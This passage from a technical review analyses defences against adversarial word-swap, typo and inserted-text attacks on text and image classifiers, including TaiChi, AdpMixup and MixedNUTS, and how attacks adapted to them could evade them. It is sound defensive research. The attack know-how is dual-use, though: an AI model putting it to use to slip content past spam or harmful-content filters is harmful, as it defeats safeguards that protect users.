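Text classifiers may have a similar set of examples, such as attacked reviews whose original label no longer fits. If the teacher is still confident in that label, the student can match the teacher only by learning a wrong meaning for the replacement word or by memorising the sentence. A text version of the entropy test would measure whether the teacher is less certain on edited reviews that human readers have relabelled. TaiChi's adversarial model trains on hard labels for such edits, so it could easily be an overconfident teacher,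 although the pull from the clean model should soften its predictions somewhat.

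## Can the two models be combined after training instead?

TaiChi and distillation both need a training run in which one model learns from another. Someone who already has an accurate classifier and a robust one could skip that run and combine the finished models by averaging their weights or output probabilities. In tests on text, averaging the weights of whole networks worked badly, but averaging the weights of small add-on modules worked well. Averaging probabilities has worked well on images.

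### Why the average of two good networks can be bad

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a network halfway between two others may behave like neither. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

$$f(x) = a_1\max(0,\,w_1x) + a_2\max(0,\,w_2x)$$

With $w = (1,-1)$ and $a = (1,-1)$, the network returns $x$ for every input. Swapping the two units gives $w = (-1,1)$ and $a = (-1,1)$, which computes the same function. But averaging the weights of these two networks gives all zeros, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

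Two copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with their units in the same order, which makes such a complete mismatch unlikely. How well they average then depends on how far training moves them apart. If $f$ is a logit, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, $d = \theta_1 - \theta_2$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, a second-order expansion gives

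$$f\big(\beta\theta_1 + (1-\beta)\theta_2\big) \approx \beta f(\theta_1) + (1-\beta)f(\theta_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(1-\beta)\,d^\top H d$$

When two models have similar weights, averaging the weights gives almost the same result as averaging the logits. The last term is the error, which grows with the square of the distance between the weights.

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, averaged adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into a pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes only these weights, which can be as few as 0.1% of the total, and leaves the shared base model unchanged. They trained one adapter on clean text and another on attacked text, and compared several ways of combining them on five two-class tasks, including SST-2 and IMDB.

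| RoBERTa | Clean text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-only | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial-only | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Average of whole models | 77.1% | 59.8% |
| Average of adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| AdpMixup | 91.6% | 71.4% |

*Accuracy averaged over five tasks and four word-level attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PS. AdpMixup is Nguyen and Le's own method.*

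Averaging whole models gave clean accuracy 14.6 points below that of the clean-only model, while averaging adapters gave a drop of only 1.1 points. The loss from averaging whole models also varied with the task and the attack. When the attacked training texts came from TextFooler, averaging lowered clean accuracy on QNLI from 94.8% to 67.0% but left RTE at 85.1%. When they came from PWWS, clean accuracy was 93.7% on QNLI but only 62.5% on RTE. It may therefore be hard to predict whether two fully fine-tuned models can be averaged without trying it.

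Two figures in the table don't match the results in the paper's appendix. Those results give a mean clean accuracy of 81.6% for the whole-model average, not 77.1%, and a mean accuracy on attacked text of 72.8% for the adversarial-only model, not 69.8%. The second correction matters more because it puts AdpMixup slightly below the adversarial-only model on attacked text, as Nguyen and Le write. Neither correction changes the conclusion that averaging adapters works much better than averaging whole models.

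The explanation for this is plausible but untested. Training only a few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in the model, and Nguyen and Le trained BERT's adapters with a learning rate 8 to 20 times as high as for full fine-tuning. They don't report how far apart the models ended up. They note that the combined model lost more accuracy on BERT, whose adapters were four times as wide as RoBERTa's, but the two base models also differ in other ways.

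Averaging a small trained part of a network had already worked for images. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained one vision transformer on clean and attacked images together, with a separate classification token (a learned vector the network uses to collect information about the whole image) for each kind. Linear combinations of the two tokens gave models ranging from the most accurate to the most robust. Chen and colleagues compared TaiChi only with averages of whole networks, the weaker kind of averaging judging by Nguyen and Le's evidence.

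### A new mixture for every text

A fixed average gives an ordinary review and an attacked one the same mixture of adapters. AdpMixup chooses a new mixture for each text, based on how uncertain the models are. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(P) = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

For two classes, its highest value is 0.69.

To set the scale, Nguyen and Le record the clean model's entropy on 100 clean training texts and keep the lowest and highest values. If $C$ is the clean model's prediction for a new text, the first coefficient is

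$$b_{\text{clean}} = \frac{H_{\max} - H(C)}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}$$

It is near 1 when the clean model is sure and near 0 when it is unsure. A second coefficient, $b_{\text{adv}}$, comes from the adversarial model's entropy. Nguyen and Le don't write out its formula, but it presumably rises with that entropy, so that an unsure adversarial model shifts the mixture towards the clean adapter. The final coefficient is the average of the two, and it sets the weights of the merged model:

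$$\beta = \frac{b_{\text{clean}} + b_{\text{adv}}}{2}, \qquad \theta = \theta_0 + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the shared base and the two $\Delta$ terms are the adapters. The merged model then processes the text again and outputs the answer.

Suppose the entropies of the 100 texts ranged from 0 to 0.69. If the clean model is 99% sure of a new text's label, the entropy is 0.06 and $b_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.92. If it is only 57% sure, the entropy is 0.68 and $b_{\text{clean}}$ falls to 0.01. With $b_{\text{adv}}$ at 0.5 in both cases, the clean adapter gets 71% of the weight for the first text and 26% for the second.

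Most of AdpMixup's advantage over the whole-model average came from using adapters. Compared with the fixed adapter average, choosing a coefficient for each text raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and accuracy on attacked text by 4.7 points. With RoBERTa and TextFooler, the coefficient $\beta$ had a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.39 on MRPC, a task that tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so many of the coefficients must have been close to 0 or 1, and AdpMixup often seems to switch between adapters more than it blends them.

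The adapter AdpMixup switches to may have partly learned to reverse the clean model's answers, a shortcut that TaiChi's training set also permits. With BERT on SST-2, the adversarial-only model trained on PWWS texts classified 82.6% of PWWS-attacked sentences correctly but only 19.3% of ordinary ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Reversal can't be all it learned, because the clean-only model was right on 40.2% of the attacked sentences, and reversing its answers would give only 59.8%. AdpMixup's own clean accuracy on SST-2 was 91.7%, less than a point below the clean-only model's, so the coefficient protects most ordinary reviews from this behaviour, but those on which the clean model is unsure are still at risk.

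### Texts from other attacks

Nguyen and Le also tested AdpMixup on attacks that had produced none of its training texts. They used two character-level attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, alongside the four word-level ones. (They count TextBugger as character-level, although it also swaps whole words.)

| Attacked test texts | Clean-only | AdpMixup, same attack in training | Another attack of the same type | Attack of the other type |
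|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 49.7% | 71.4% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Character-level | 59.3% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 65.3% |

*RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over the five tasks and the attack pairs tested.*

Training on typos gave more than half as much benefit against word swaps as training on the word-swap attack itself. Training on word swaps gave about a third as much benefit against typos as training on typos did. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from something that both kinds of attacked text share. That part could reflect genuine robustness or a tendency to reverse the clean model's answers when the clean model is unsure.

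AdpMixup can combine several adversarial adapters by computing a merged model for each and averaging the results. Increasing the number of known attacks from one to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy on unseen word-level attacks from 65.7% to 69.1% and left its clean accuracy at 91.6%. With the fixed adapter average, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 76.4% on clean text and from 64.7% to 59.8% on attacked text. A coefficient that depends on the text seems to matter more as the number of adapters grows.

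The comparison with AMDA, a rival method that trains a model on blends of clean and attacked examples, is less convincing. AMDA matched AdpMixup on TextFooler texts but scored 62.5% against AdpMixup's 64.2% on texts from PS. These figures match those for MRPC, whose test set has 408 sentence pairs, so AdpMixup's lead amounts to seven pairs.

These accuracies on attacked text are all high, even for undefended models. Undefended RoBERTa classified 42.4% of TextFooler's SST-2 texts correctly in Nguyen and Le's tests, but a smaller version classified only 6.2% correctly in tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues. Nguyen and Le set strict similarity limits for the attack, which probably explains part of the difference. They also describe testing on attacked texts prepared in advance, rather than with an attack that queried the merged model to find its weaknesses. AdpMixup's 71.4% is therefore not comparable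 with TaiChi's 20.3% under TextFooler.

### When an attacked text leaves the clean model confident

AdpMixup assumes that the clean model's prediction on an attacked text is close to uniform, which Nguyen and Le state but don't measure. The assumption has some basis, because attacks like TextFooler stop as soon as the label changes, which often leaves the text just past the decision boundary. But an attacker could keep changing the text after that point, and then the assumption may not hold.

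*ADDMU* (2022) studies "far-boundary" attacks, which produce texts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. In one of its examples, an ordinary attack changed "rock" to "trembles" in a post about a football team and left the classifier 57% confident. Confidence reaches 95% in its examples of attacked texts, and people would still find the far-boundary changes hard to spot. Ordinary attacks can also cause high-confidence errors. In the TextAttack example of "perfect" and "spotless", the classifier went from 99% positive to 100% negative, and most of the PWWS texts that Chen and colleagues plotted were far from the boundary.

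On such a text, the entropy calculation favours the wrong adapter. When the clean model is 95% confident, the entropy is 0.20 and $b_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.71, not much below the 0.92 of an ordinary text with 99% confidence. At 100% confidence, $b_{\text{clean}}$ is 1, so the fooled adapter gets at least half the weight ($\beta \geq 0.5$) however sure the adversarial model is of the correct answer. The merged model may still answer correctly, since the fixed average with $\beta = 0.5$ scored 66.7% on attacked text, but choosing $\beta$ for each text no longer gives an advantage.

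Even the prepared texts often failed to raise the clean model's entropy enough. In a test with 1,000 inputs, 150 of them attacked, Nguyen and Le used $\beta$ as a detector and flagged any text with $\beta$ below 0.4 as suspicious. The detector missed a quarter of the attacked texts. An attacker who knew the rule could search for edits that change the label but keep the clean model's entropy low. AdpMixup most needs to be tested against this kind of attack.

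### Mixing probabilities

Mixing outputs avoids the problem of incompatible weights, because each network stays as it was and both read every input. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combined a standard image classifier with a robust one in this way. If $S_k$ and $R_k$ are the probabilities that the standard and robust models give to class $k$, the mixture gives it

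$$M_k = (1-\alpha)\,S_k + \alpha\,R_k$$

The method needs no further training, and the developer can change $\alpha$ at any time.

Suppose an attack has completely fooled the standard model, so that it gives a wrong class $j$ a probability of 1. The correct class $y$ then gets $\alpha R_y$ in the mixture, and the wrong one gets $(1-\alpha) + \alpha R_j$. The mixture is right only if $\alpha R_y$ is larger, which means

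$$R_y - R_j > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The left side is the robust model's margin, the gap between its probability for the correct class and its highest probability for any other class. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less, the required margin is at least 1, which no model can exceed, so the robust model needs more than half the weight. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the standard model is certain of its wrong answer. If the standard model is less certain, the robust model can correct the mistake with a smaller margin. In the image tests, the standard model came close to the worst case, with an average margin of 0.998 on its wrong answers under a PGD attack.

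The same threshold applies on ordinary input when the standard model is right and the robust model wrongly prefers class $j$. The correct class gets $(1-\alpha) + \alpha R_y$ and the wrong one gets $\alpha R_j$, so the standard model corrects the mistake only if

$$R_j - R_y < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ the threshold is $0.4/0.6 = 0.67$, and with $\alpha = 0.8$ it is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. Suppose two reviews are favourable, one attacked and one unaltered. The robust model correctly gives the attacked review an 80% chance of being positive, but wrongly gives the unaltered one only 30%. The standard model is fully confident about both, but wrong on the attacked review and right on the unaltered one.

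| Review | Robust model's margin | Positive in mixture, α = 0.6 | Positive in mixture, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.6 for the correct class | 48% (wrong) | 64% (right) |
| Unaltered | 0.4 for the wrong class | 58% (right) | 44% (wrong) |

At the lower weight, the standard model's output determines both predictions, so the combined model gets the unaltered review right and the attacked one wrong. The higher weight reverses both results. The combined model gets both reviews right at any weight between 0.625 and 0.714, because the robust model's margin is larger when it is right (0.6) than when it is wrong (0.4).

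With two classes and a fully confident standard model, the mixture outputs the robust model's prediction when that model's confidence exceeds $1/(2\alpha)$, and the standard model's prediction otherwise. This threshold is 83% for $\alpha = 0.6$ and 62.5% for $\alpha = 0.8$.

Bai and colleagues mix probabilities rather than logits because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far a fooled model can shift the mixture. Suppose the standard model scores the wrong class 20 logits above the correct one, and the robust model scores the correct class 3 logits above the wrong one. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a mixture of logits would score the wrong class higher by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 3 = 1.6$. The robust model's margin in probability is 0.91, far above the required 0.25, so a mixture of probabilities stays correct.

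The rule also turns a guarantee for the robust model into one for the mixture. If each of the robust model's probabilities changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, a change of size $r$ can reduce its margin $m$ by at most $2Lr$. The mixture therefore keeps its answer for every change up to

$$r = \frac{1}{2L}\left(m - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)$$

For a margin of 0.9, the combined model's guaranteed distance is 72% of the robust model's own when $\alpha = 0.8$, but only 26% when $\alpha = 0.6$. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that divide their work among several subnetworks. It also keeps $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, and its guarantee grows with the robust model's margin.

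### Confident when right, unsure when wrong

Mixing works well only if the robust model has large margins on attacked inputs it gets right and small ones on ordinary inputs it gets wrong. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured both margins for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The average margin was 0.77 on PGD-attacked images it classified correctly and 0.43 on ordinary images it got wrong. The threshold of 0.67 for $\alpha = 0.6$ lies between these averages. Individual margins varied widely, though, and the medians were further apart, at 0.93 and 0.38.

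The standard model, by contrast, was more confident when an attack had fooled it than when it classified an ordinary image correctly, with average margins of 0.998 and 0.982. A method that used this model's uncertainty to recognise attacks, as AdpMixup partly does, would fail on these images. Probability mixing relies on the robust model's confidence instead.

When Bai and colleagues varied $\alpha$, accuracy under an attack on the whole mixture rose from near zero to more than 30% around $\alpha = 0.5$, as the rule predicts. That was about two thirds of the robust model's own accuracy under attack. When $\alpha$ was above 0.55, attacking the whole mixture lowered its accuracy more than attacking either model alone and passing the altered images to the mixture. Testing a combination only on inputs altered to fool one of its models therefore overstates its robustness.

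### Learning the weight

A fixed $\alpha$ is a compromise, since the best weight differs between inputs. A function $\alpha(x)$ that always chose a model with the right answer would give the mixture the standard model's clean accuracy and the robust model's robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues prove that such a function exists under mild conditions, but their proof uses the correct labels to define it, so it gives no way to find one.

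Their practical version, adaptive smoothing, trains a third network to choose the weight. This mixing network takes internal features from both classifiers, which stay frozen, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its loss combines the mixture's classification error with a penalty for favouring the wrong model. The penalty is necessary because the robust model had nearly memorised its training set, classifying 93.0% of attacked training images correctly but only 45.6% of attacked test images. Training on classification error alone would therefore have done little to teach the mixing network when to favour the other model.

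The mixing network gives an attacker a new target, because lowering $\alpha$ gives more weight to the fragile model. In one CIFAR-100 test, Bai and colleagues trained the network on attacks that ignored its gradient. Accuracy was 40.0% under the same kind of attack and 30.6% once the attack could use that gradient. Training on stronger attacks, including ones that tried to lower $\alpha$, made the network more resistant to attack. The resulting mixture had 80.9% clean accuracy and 32.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.2% and 37.0% for the robust model alone. Adding an attack component aimed at $\alpha$ reduced the 32.9% by only 0.1 points.

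Liu and Zhao (2021), in *Towards Both Accurate and Robust Neural Networks without Extra Data*, combined several networks at an earlier stage, by training one linear layer on their features. Adding a standard network to a robust one raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.2% to 86.3% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.8% to 53.3%. Adding a third, mildly robust network raised clean accuracy to 90.0% with almost no further loss of accuracy under PGD. The standard network may have helped so little because features, like logits, have no upper limit, so the linear layer can't safely give much weight to a network that an attack can easily fool.

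### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the mixing network and adjusts the two models' confidence instead. It makes the standard model fully confident in whichever class it ranks highest, which is the case the margin rule describes. It then reshapes the robust model's logits to enlarge its large margins and shrink its small ones.

MixedNUTS reshapes each input's logits by first rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then adding a constant $c$ and pushing low values towards zero, and finally raising the result to a power $p$ and multiplying it by $s$. The power increases the lead of a class that is clearly ahead, but when two classes are close, both values stay small and the margin shrinks.

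A search over 512 combinations sets $s$, $p$ and $c$. For each combination, it picks the $\alpha$ that keeps 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers on attacked images above the margin threshold. It then chooses the combination with the fewest robust-model mistakes on clean images above the same threshold. The search needs about 1,000 images and takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, not counting the time to attack those images.

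| CIFAR-100 images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Robust model | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.2% | 38.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% |

MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust model, about half of the gap between the two models, and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing gained two more points of clean accuracy but lost more than four times as much robust accuracy. The reshaping accounts for much of the result. On a sample of 1,000 images, a plain mixture of the same two models reached 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS. Clean accuracy improved less where the robust model was already accurate. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 93.3% to 95.2%, while robust accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.7%.

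A fully confident standard model has no useful gradient, which could hide weaknesses from an attack, as defensive distillation did. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked MixedNUTS through a smooth stand-in for the mixture and measured a robust accuracy of 41.8%. When the stand-in kept the full reshaping step, which can also block gradients, the figure was 43.0%. This 1.2-point difference between attacks is larger than the reported loss of robustness.

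### Probability mixing on text

Bai and colleagues tested their mixtures only on images, but the margin rule does not depend on pixels. If a robust text classifier keeps a large enough margin after every permitted word swap, the mixture's prediction also stays the same. The interval bounds that Jia and colleagues used for word swaps could in principle guarantee such a margin.

MixedNUTS would not work unchanged for two-class sentiment analysis. Its first step rescales the logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which always turns two logits into 1 and −1, whether the model was 51% or 99% sure. This would erase the confidence that the method depends on. Skipping the step would not help much, because with two classes, any reshaping that preserves the order of the margins has the same effect as choosing a different $\alpha$. The method would be better suited to a task with more classes, such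 as the six question types in TREC.

The choice of robust model would also matter. An adversarial-only classifier like Nguyen and Le's, which mislabelled four in five ordinary SST-2 sentences, would be a poor choice unless it had low confidence in nearly all of those labels. A model trained with adversarial data augmentation makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary text, so the standard model would have less to correct. No choice of robust model would protect the mixture from an attack that fools both models, and many robust text classifiers still misclassify most of the text that TextFooler edits.

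The missing measurements are the robust text classifier's margins on attacked texts it gets right and on ordinary texts it gets wrong. TextFooler would overestimate the margins on attacked texts, because it stops once it has changed the label and doesn't search for the smallest margin when it can't change it. A better test would attack the mixture directly and keep the edits that bring the robust model's margin closest to the threshold. This would require only two already trained classifiers.

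## Which attacks does the transferred robustness cover?

Robust accuracy measures resistance to one attack program under one set of rules. A real attacker can use a different program, so a developer who wants to serve a fused clean model needs to know how much of its robustness would remain. The TaiChi experiments can't show this, because Chen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's algorithm, and they make the training texts with the same program that they use in the test.

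A separate TaiChi model also seems to have been trained for each attack. In the main results, TaiChi's clean accuracy is an average over the four attacks, which makes sense only if there were four models. The robust accuracies on SST-2, from 20.3% under TextFooler to 51.0% under TextBugger, would then come from four different classifiers, and a developer can serve only one. Nobody has published results for the model trained on TextFooler's texts under the other three attacks.

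### What attack-made training texts give away

Zhu, Liu and colleagues left AdpMixup and SemRoDe out of their main comparison because both defences train on texts edited by an attack, and they object that such texts leak information about the attack. TextFooler takes its replacement words from a fixed set of word vectors, so a model trained on thousands of its edits has already seen many of the words it is likely to insert, each with the original text's label. An attack that takes its synonyms from another source could insert words that the model has never seen as replacements.

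To see how much training on altered texts helps, they used TextFooler to alter SST-2 training sentences and added these to the training data for their own method, PGD with learned weights. They did the same on QNLI, then tested both models with TextFooler.

| BERT | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, no attacked texts | 89.0% | 16.1% |
| SST-2, TextFooler texts added | 92.7% | 52.5% |
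| QNLI, no attacked texts | 87.9% | 16.8% |
| QNLI, TextFooler texts added | 92.4% | 45.3% |

By their count, robust accuracy rose by 36.5 points on SST-2 and 28.5 on QNLI.

The test shows that training on texts made by an attack helps greatly against that attack, but it doesn't show why. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest leaked word lists as a possible explanation. They say the leak could also help against other attack programs, because the programs share some of their word lists, but this comparison included no other program. Clean accuracy also rose by about four points, although adding attacked texts usually lowers it, so some other change in training may have contributed to both gains.

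A good reply to the objection is that defenders often know the common attacks. All four programs in the TaiChi tests are public and come in one free toolkit. Someone trying to get a message past a spam filter would probably try a ready-made program first, and a defender who has trained on its output is better protected against that person. Learning that "spotless" can be praise is also useful no matter who inserts the word.

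But this reply only justifies a claim about known attacks. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes the robustness from adversarial training as mostly confined to the attacks seen in training. Unlike TaiChi, *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a detector for attacked texts, assumes that the defender has no adversarial examples. The cross-attack tests of AdpMixup by Nguyen and Le are more encouraging. AdpMixup kept about three quarters of its gain against word-level attacks when the test texts came from a different word-level attack. However, those texts were prepared in advance, which makes a test much easier to pass.

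### Fresh attacks on the served model

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much easier it is for a classifier to withstand saved adversarial sentences than a new attack in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the altered sentences. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested each copy on the saved sentences and under a new attack.

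| BERT on SST-2, no defence | Accuracy on saved texts | Accuracy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model that the saved texts targeted | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| First retrained copy | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| Second retrained copy | 45.8% | 3.0% |

Retraining without any defence appeared to add 40 points of robustness. On IMDB reviews, one copy scored 76.6% on saved adversarial texts but 1.6% under a fresh attack, probably because TextFooler's edits often only just cross the target model's decision boundary, and another copy's boundary is slightly different.

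Chen and colleagues don't say whether they attacked each model directly or reused texts saved from an attack on plain BERT, but their results suggest direct attacks. Their FreeLB and PGD models scored 8.3% and 10.6% on SST-2 under TextFooler, while even an undefended copy of BERT would probably have scored about 45% on saved texts.

AdpMixup's results look different. Si and colleagues' retrained copies of RoBERTa scored 41.6% and 40.9% on saved texts, so the use of saved texts could by itself explain why undefended RoBERTa scored 42.4% in Nguyen and Le's tests of AdpMixup.

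Ordinary adversarial data augmentation gave BERT some robustness to fresh attacks on SST-2. It raised accuracy from 14.8% to 27.2% under PWWS and from 3.0% to 9.0% under TextFooler, though the model still misclassified most attacked sentences. Si and colleagues conclude that augmentation is ineffective, because the augmented models did well on saved texts and poorly under fresh attacks, but these gains show that their conclusion is too strong.

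A fair test of TaiChi would use attacks that had no part in its training and run them from scratch against the clean model that answers real inputs. Chen and colleagues have the four models and the four attacks, but 12 of the 16 combinations are missing on SST-2. Running those on 1,000 sentences each, at TextFooler's average of 169 queries per sentence, would take about two million classifications of short texts, which requires little compute. The most informative pair would be PWWS and TextFooler, because PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet and TextFooler takes them from word vectors. If robustness dropped sharply between the two, that would support the leaked-list explanation.

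An attacker who knows how the defence works and looks for words outside its training lists would be even harder to withstand. Other kinds of text defence also lack tests against such attackers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys three defences for text classifiers that corrupt the input with noise or masking and then reconstruct it. It found no published diffusion-based attack that adapts to any of them.

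### Memorised robustness

Even against a known attack, a model may be robust only on the texts it trained on. Lee and Chung's student models for images showed this robust overfitting, and Zhu and Rao (2023) found it in BERT in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained on SST-2 with three embedding-space methods, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT, using ten attack steps per text, and tracked the models for 100 epochs.

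The loss on attacked training texts fell almost to zero within a few epochs, but the loss on attacked test texts kept rising. To check whether the models had memorised the attacks, Zhu and Rao attacked the training texts again from new random starting points. The FreeLB and TA-VAT models still classified nearly all of these texts correctly, while InfoBERT did somewhat worse.

Once the number of attack steps exceeded the ten used in training, accuracy began to fall sharply, even on the training texts. The models had therefore learned to resist an attack of a particular strength on particular sentences.

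A rising test loss doesn't have to mean more mistakes. If a model already misclassifies a text and its probability for the correct class drops from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 while accuracy stays the same. Some of the damage was real, though, because a method that stopped the rise also improved accuracy on attacked test texts. This method, called flooding, replaces the training loss $J_0$ with

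$$J = |J_0 - b| + b$$

where $b$ is a small constant. With $b = 0.1$, a training loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, so the optimizer pushes the original loss back up towards 0.1. The model can no longer fit every attacked training text perfectly. Two more familiar remedies did little. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, did not stop the rise in test loss, and dropout stopped it only at rates so high that accuracy suffered badly.

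Reducing overfitting to embedding-space attacks did not reliably make models more robust to edited text. Under TextFooler on SST-2, flooding raised FreeLB's accuracy from 8.9% to 11.9% but lowered TA-VAT's from 14.6% to 11.2%. With 872 test sentences, neither change is much larger than sampling error. On AG News, with a DeBERTa model, flooding again helped FreeLB slightly and hurt TA-VAT.

TaiChi could be more prone to memorisation because it reuses one fixed set of attacked texts, while these methods create new shifts in every epoch. But it trains for only three epochs, which leaves less time to memorise. One could check this by attacking the served model on its own training sentences and comparing the result with the 20.3% on test sentences. A large gap would mean that much of the robustness is specific to the training texts.

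### Edits that should change the answer

All these tests count a changed label as a failure. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer after an edit has changed the meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls the two errors fickleness and obstinacy. An obstinate classifier might still answer "positive" after someone replaces "great" with "terrible" in a review.

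They suspected that training against fickleness makes models more obstinate. Their main test used MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT with SAFER, which replaces random words with synonyms at each training step. The synonym attack could change any number of words. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and counted as a success if the model's answer stayed the same.

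Over 15 epochs, SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate from about 36% to 11% but raised the antonym attack's success rate from 56% to 63%. Both starting rates are slightly higher in the final results.

| BERT on MNLI | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Training with the A2T attack | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
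| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced training (triplet version) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only clean and robust accuracy would have missed the harm. The increase in antonym success is well outside the variation between the three training runs, and it was larger for RoBERTa, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Adversarial training with A2T, which gave less protection against synonyms, left antonym success about the same, so the harm seems to depend on the training method or its strength.

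The antonym figures probably overstate the number of real errors. An antonym doesn't always change the correct answer, and when it doesn't, a model that keeps its answer is right. In an example from Chen, Ji and Evans, changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" makes no difference because the relevant claim comes later in the sentence. Some of the rise from SAFER could come from such harmless cases. Chen, Ji and Evans limited their main experiments to pairs of sentences, where one antonym is likely to break the relationship. They tried a toxicity dataset too, but dropped it because inserting toxic words already fooled the models almost every time.

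They attribute this to permitted edits that don't match human judgements of meaning. Robust training teaches the model to give the same answer for every text within some distance of the original, but some of those texts can have a different correct answer. Word vectors make this likely, since they often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.

A consistency loss carries the same risk because it penalises any difference between two predictions, including a correct one. Suppose a very simple sentiment model gives each word a score. Ordinary reviews favour a score of $a = 2$ for "riveting" and $b = -1$ for "baffling", but an attack has swapped the two words, and training treats the swap as harmless. With a consistency weight $c$, the model minimises

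$$(a-2)^2 + (b+1)^2 + c\,(a-b)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a + b = 1$ and $a - b = 3/(1+2c)$.

| Consistency weight $c$ | Score of "riveting" | Score of "baffling" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At a weight of 4, "baffling" counts as mild praise in every review, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

TaiChi's contrastive loss and its KL loss on attacked text could both have this effect whenever an edit has changed the meaning. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the vectors of sentences with opposite labels and found 0.594 in plain BERT and 0.628 in TaiChi, so TaiChi did not simply push all sentences together. But the fixed sentence they used for each comparison usually shares few words with the review, so the result can't show whether the model detects a single-word change that reverses a review's meaning.

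The remedy of Chen, Ji and Evans is to train on both kinds of edit. For each text $x$, they make a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$, and add a contrastive loss to ordinary training. The triplet version is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s) + m - d(x,x_a)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two texts' vectors and $m$ is a margin, which they set to 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 from the original and the antonym version only 0.1, the loss is 1.1. Moving the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.8 lowers it to 0.3. Training therefore has to distinguish the two edits and can't reduce the loss just by making the model insensitive to both.

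On MNLI, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3%, but the model kept less than half of SAFER's protection against synonym attacks. The result also depends on knowing the attack in advance, because the antonyms in training and testing both came from WordNet. A test with opposites from another source, or with whole phrases such as "far from great", would show whether the model had learned about opposites in general.

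The same idea would fit into TaiChi fairly easily, though nobody appears to have tried it. The contrastive loss now pushes away unrelated reviews, and an antonym version of the review would be a better choice. The KL losses would still reward agreement, so the antonym versions probably need their own label losses, with the opposite label in a two-class task.

### From swapped words to inserted text

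An attacker can also add new words without changing the original ones. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters under attacks that append a short string of tokens to the text. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model and added the resulting examples to its training data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks.

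Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one that appended its string to the same place. They were less robust when the string moved. When it appeared 90% of the way through a spam message, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the start of the message, although Howe and colleagues ran this compute-heavy test only once per model. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, would be among the smaller models in their study.

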